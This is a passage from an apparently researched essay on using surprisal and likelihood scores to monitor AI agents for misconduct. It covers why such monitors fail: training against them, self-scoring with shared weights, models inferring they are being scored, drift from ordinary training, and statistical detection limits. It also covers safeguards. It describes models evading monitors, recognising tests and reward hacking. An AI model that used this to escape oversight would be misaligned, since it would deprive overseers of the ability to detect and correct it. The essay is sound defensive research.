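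Models optimized against text detectors also learn to lower their scores, but Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) found in *Residuals of Humanity* that the effect only partly carried over to detectors not used in training.

These experiments show that optimization can make a score unreliable, at least in small models. None of them trained a frontier system with a likelihood monitor for misconduct in its reward, so we can only infer how quickly such a monitor would fail there.

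### When the scoring model is the watched model

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action 90% of the time in some situation and a harmless one otherwise. An independent reference model gives the harmful action a probability of 1 in 10,000. The surprisals, in nats, are:

| Action | Probability, watched model | Surprisal | Probability, reference | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
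| Harmless | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

As with the agent that habitually deleted logs, the harmful action is normal by the agent's own probabilities. If further training raises the action's probability from 90% to 99%, its surprisal under the agent falls from 0.1 to 0.01 nats, while its surprisal under the reference stays at 9.2 nats. A monitor that uses the agent's own weights therefore rates the action as more normal as the habit gets stronger, without the agent having to do anything to change the rating.

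*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that get stuck while reasoning. One monitor adds up the gap between each token's surprisal and the entropy at its position, and raises an alarm when the total drifts too far from zero. This gap averages zero for any text the model samples itself, whether the reasoning is sound or not. When a model repeats one sentence with near certainty, surprisal and entropy are both close to zero, so the total hardly changes. In a check on artificial token streams, this monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops.

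Asking a model how sure it is can fail in a similar way. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) tested whether a system could tell concepts it had been taught from concepts it had not, some of them invented. A separate, frozen detector had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's stated confidence and 0.292 for the probability it gave to "yes, I know". The last figure means that this probability tended to be higher for the unfamiliar concepts. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models are also more lenient when they judge actions they have just taken.

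Using different weights is not enough if the reference receives the same misleading context, such as an injected instruction. If the reference follows the instruction half the time, the surprisal of the harmful action drops from 9.2 nats to 0.7.

The shared-weights failure follows from the definition of surprisal, but how often real agents have harmful habits this strong is an empirical question.

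### When the system can tell that someone is scoring it

A system that can detect when it is being scored can produce different probabilities then than it does otherwise. In that case, the overseer's measurements reveal little about the system's probabilities when it isn't being scored.

*Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) models how a system might come to suspect that someone is monitoring its reasoning. If B is the strength of its belief, each new clue changes the log-odds by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio Λ, which is how much more probable the clue is with a monitor than without one:

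ln [B / (1 − B)] after = ln [B / (1 − B)] before + ln Λ

If a system starts with a 1% belief that it is being monitored and encounters two independent clues, each 20 times as probable with a monitor as without one, its belief rises to about 80%. In this model, the system may hold that belief without mentioning it or changing its behavior, so silence about monitoring is weak evidence that the system has not inferred it.

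The experiments in the previous section are good evidence for the recognition part, since they showed that some models detect inserted text and can often tell test transcripts from real ones. There is also good evidence that context changes a model's probabilities without any strategy. In G. and Lindsey's experiments, for example, the chat format lowered entropy after both surprising and unsurprising tokens. A test environment that differs from real use may therefore produce misleading scores even if the model doesn't know it is being tested.

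Deliberate shaping is much less certain. OpenAI asked several frontier models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, and they mostly failed. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. Choosing words so that another model's probabilities come out normal seems at least as hard, though the two skills may not go together. The result also concerns only what models can do on request, and training against a score can produce normal-looking probabilities without the model planning it.

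### When ordinary training moves the probabilities

Developers can also weaken a monitor without using it in training. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, lowers the entropy of its output but raises its log loss, the average surprisal of the reference text. Both changes are larger in larger models. If an overseer keeps the thresholds set for the base model, the tuned model's actions will tend to look more normal than before, and human-written text may look more abnormal.

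Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities again. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it raised the average probability of Llama 3.1 8B's responses, both correct and incorrect, even in a variant that trained only on tokens where the update should have lowered the probability of the sampled responses. Correct responses still had a higher average probability than incorrect ones. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with a plain reward for right answers was, by the end of training, more confident at the most important tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. Entropy at those tokens started at about 1.6 for all attempts and fell faster in the failed ones.

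In the second case, an overseer who treats high confidence as a sign of correctness would be worse off than before, and could not tell this from the scores alone. The same drift explains why clean reinforcement learning weakened the tests for leaked benchmark questions.

Developers can reduce the drift by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. *CARE-RFT* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without this penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The penalty lowered calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.210 to 0.125, but it also limited the changes that improve reasoning.

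Of the four situations, this one has the most direct evidence from ordinary training and requires the least from the system. It also makes the others harder to diagnose, because a score that falls after an update might reflect better behavior, learned evasion or only lower entropy.

### The limit on any monitor

Suppose an overseer had a perfect reference and unlimited computing power. A monitor could still detect only as much as the data allow.

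Let p be the watched system's distribution over actions and r the distribution of a normal system. Any monitor amounts to a list of outcomes that raise an alarm. Its detection rate is the probability of that list under p, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same list under r. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in probability that p and r assign to any list of outcomes, so

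detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(p, r)

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this inequality to human and machine text. It shows that a likelihood-ratio test reaches the limit and that the limit rises as the overseer collects more samples.

Total variation is awkward to compute for long sequences. Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is easier to work with, as the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses the version for n independent samples, in which the relative entropies simply add up:

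TV ≤ √(n × KL / 2)

Suppose the relative entropy is 0.0002 nats per action. That is about the value for an agent that picks one of two tools 51% of the time when a normal agent picks it 50% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, the bound for this case and the approximate gap that the best possible test achieves.

| Independent actions | Pinsker bound | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
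| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 68 |

With 1,000 actions and a false-positive rate of 1%, Pinsker's inequality limits the detection rate to at most 33%. The best test in this example detects only about 4.5% at that false-positive rate, because its 25-point gap occurs at a much higher one. At 10,000 actions, the inequality no longer limits the detection rate.

Real actions are seldom independent. The bound still holds if 0.0002 is the average divergence at each step, given everything that came before.

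The same inequality also limits harm. It applies to any set of outcomes, including the harmful ones, so the watched system's chance of causing harm can exceed the normal system's by at most TV. A system that stays close enough to normal to escape every test of its actions therefore can't be much more harmful than normal on average. That limit may not be enough, since even a tiny increase in the chance of a catastrophe may be unacceptable.

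A low relative entropy doesn't mean that every action looks ordinary, either. Take a system that performs some drastic action once in 50,000 decisions, where the reference gives it a probability of 1 in 3 billion. The relative entropy is again about 0.0002 nats per decision:

0.00002 × ln(60,000) − 0.00002 ≈ 0.0002

For a single decision, the detection limit is only 0.002 percentage points, because the action almost never happens. But when it does, its surprisal under the reference is 21.8 nats, and a system with the disposition is 60,000 times as likely as a normal one to take it. Even if only one system in 1,000 has the disposition, a single occurrence makes it about 98% likely that the watched system has it.

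| Decisions observed | Chance that the action occurs | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1 in 3 million |
| 100,000 | 86% | 1 in 30,000 |

To use this evidence, the monitor has to look at the most surprising action, because 21.8 nats spread over 1,000 decisions adds only 0.02 nats to the mean. The calculation also assumes that the reference's estimate of 1 in 3 billion is right, and language models are unlikely to be accurate for events that rare. If the true rate in normal systems were 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.

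### Safeguards and what they cost

The obvious way to avoid training a model to evade a monitor is to keep the monitor's score out of the reward. Developers are reluctant to do this because they lose a way to correct the behavior the monitor finds. Wong and colleagues found this tradeoff in their experiments, where weak penalties failed to stop reward hacking and strong ones suppressed it better but increased the risk of evasion. They also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. With activation monitors, screening prevented the model from shifting its internal representations, but reward hacking still emerged in forms the monitors already missed. Screening brought no benefit when the monitors were judges that read the answers.

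Developers who decide to keep a signal out of training may still fail to do so. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random reward inputs would probably have revealed it, and the chance of missing an 8% error in 100 random episodes is indeed only about 0.02%. But a check of that size would have had less than a 1% chance of finding an earlier error that affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. Developers could instead change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and test whether the reward changes. The same test would work for a likelihood score.

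Such accidents don't necessarily destroy the signal. OpenAI investigated its own cases of accidentally graded reasoning and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. These cases involved reasoning text instead of probabilities, but a probability-based score could leak into a reward in the same way. The score can also influence the model without entering the reward, if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop.

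Using a separate model as a reference avoids the problem of shared weights. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) argues that, in general, a single number is not very informative without a reference point. Gorbett and Jana (2026) provide evidence for using a second model this way in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, where one model answered questions and another scored the answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the second model's perplexity identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In one pairing of similar-sized models, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. The second model was not always better, however. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 1B's perplexity on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a larger Qwen model's perplexity on those answers.

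How independent is a second model, though? *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture, and also when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as capabilities rise. Choosing a reference from another family helps less than one might hope. If two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad cases and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

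m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

Two monitors that each miss 20% of cases will both miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26 and 9.8% if it is 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report those two correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, where they used activation readouts to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of readout, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model matters at least as much as which family it comes from.

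An independent reference also requires extra computation and raises false alarms about legitimate skills. If a company trains its agent to use an in-house tool, a reference that was not trained on the tool may assign a surprisal of 9.2 nats to an ordinary call. Fine-tuning the reference on the agent's logs would fix this, but the reference would also learn the agent's bad behavior.

An overseer can keep the scoring secret so that the system doesn't recognize when it is being scored. This is easier with likelihoods than with questions, because likelihoods can be computed later from a stored log that includes the original context, without adding anything to the conversation. The main drawback is that outside auditors and users can't check a procedure they don't know about, although a developer could disclose that it scores some sessions and keep secret only which ones. Secrecy doesn't address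 the problems of shared weights or ordinary drift, and it becomes less effective if the results affect later training.

Combining different kinds of signal makes it harder for one failure to disable the whole monitor. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers on which a model's own uncertainty was lowest, disagreement with other models was still higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Ettifouri and colleagues replaced their failed likelihood monitor with one that combines entropy and a direct measure of repetition. It detected all the artificial loops. On real mathematics problems, about 60% of the attempts it flagged had failed, compared with 38% of all attempts. The improvement was modest, partly because most failures there were not loops.

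Each added signal brings more false alarms. If an overseer acts on an alarm from either of two monitors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate can reach 2%. Requiring both alarms lowers the rate but misses more bad cases. The signals should measure different things, since Wong and colleagues found that training against one judge weakened other judges of the same kind. Activations, file changes and payment records can provide information that the text does not, in which case the total variation limit for the text alone no longer applies.

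Even with these measures, a monitor has to be retested as the model changes. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that changes in training procedure, data or scale may make models' written reasoning harder to monitor, and proposes evaluations to track this. Developers using a likelihood monitor likewise need to remeasure its thresholds, detection rates and the direction of its score after every training stage. Each retest needs a large set of harmless cases and labelled examples of misconduct by the new version. The misconduct examples are much harder to obtain. Examples from the previous version are easier to get, but they show only how the monitor scores the old model's behavior. Developers also have to keep the test cases out of training. Redwood Research suggests that training on them, or on cases with similar surface features, might make a model better at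 recognizing tests.
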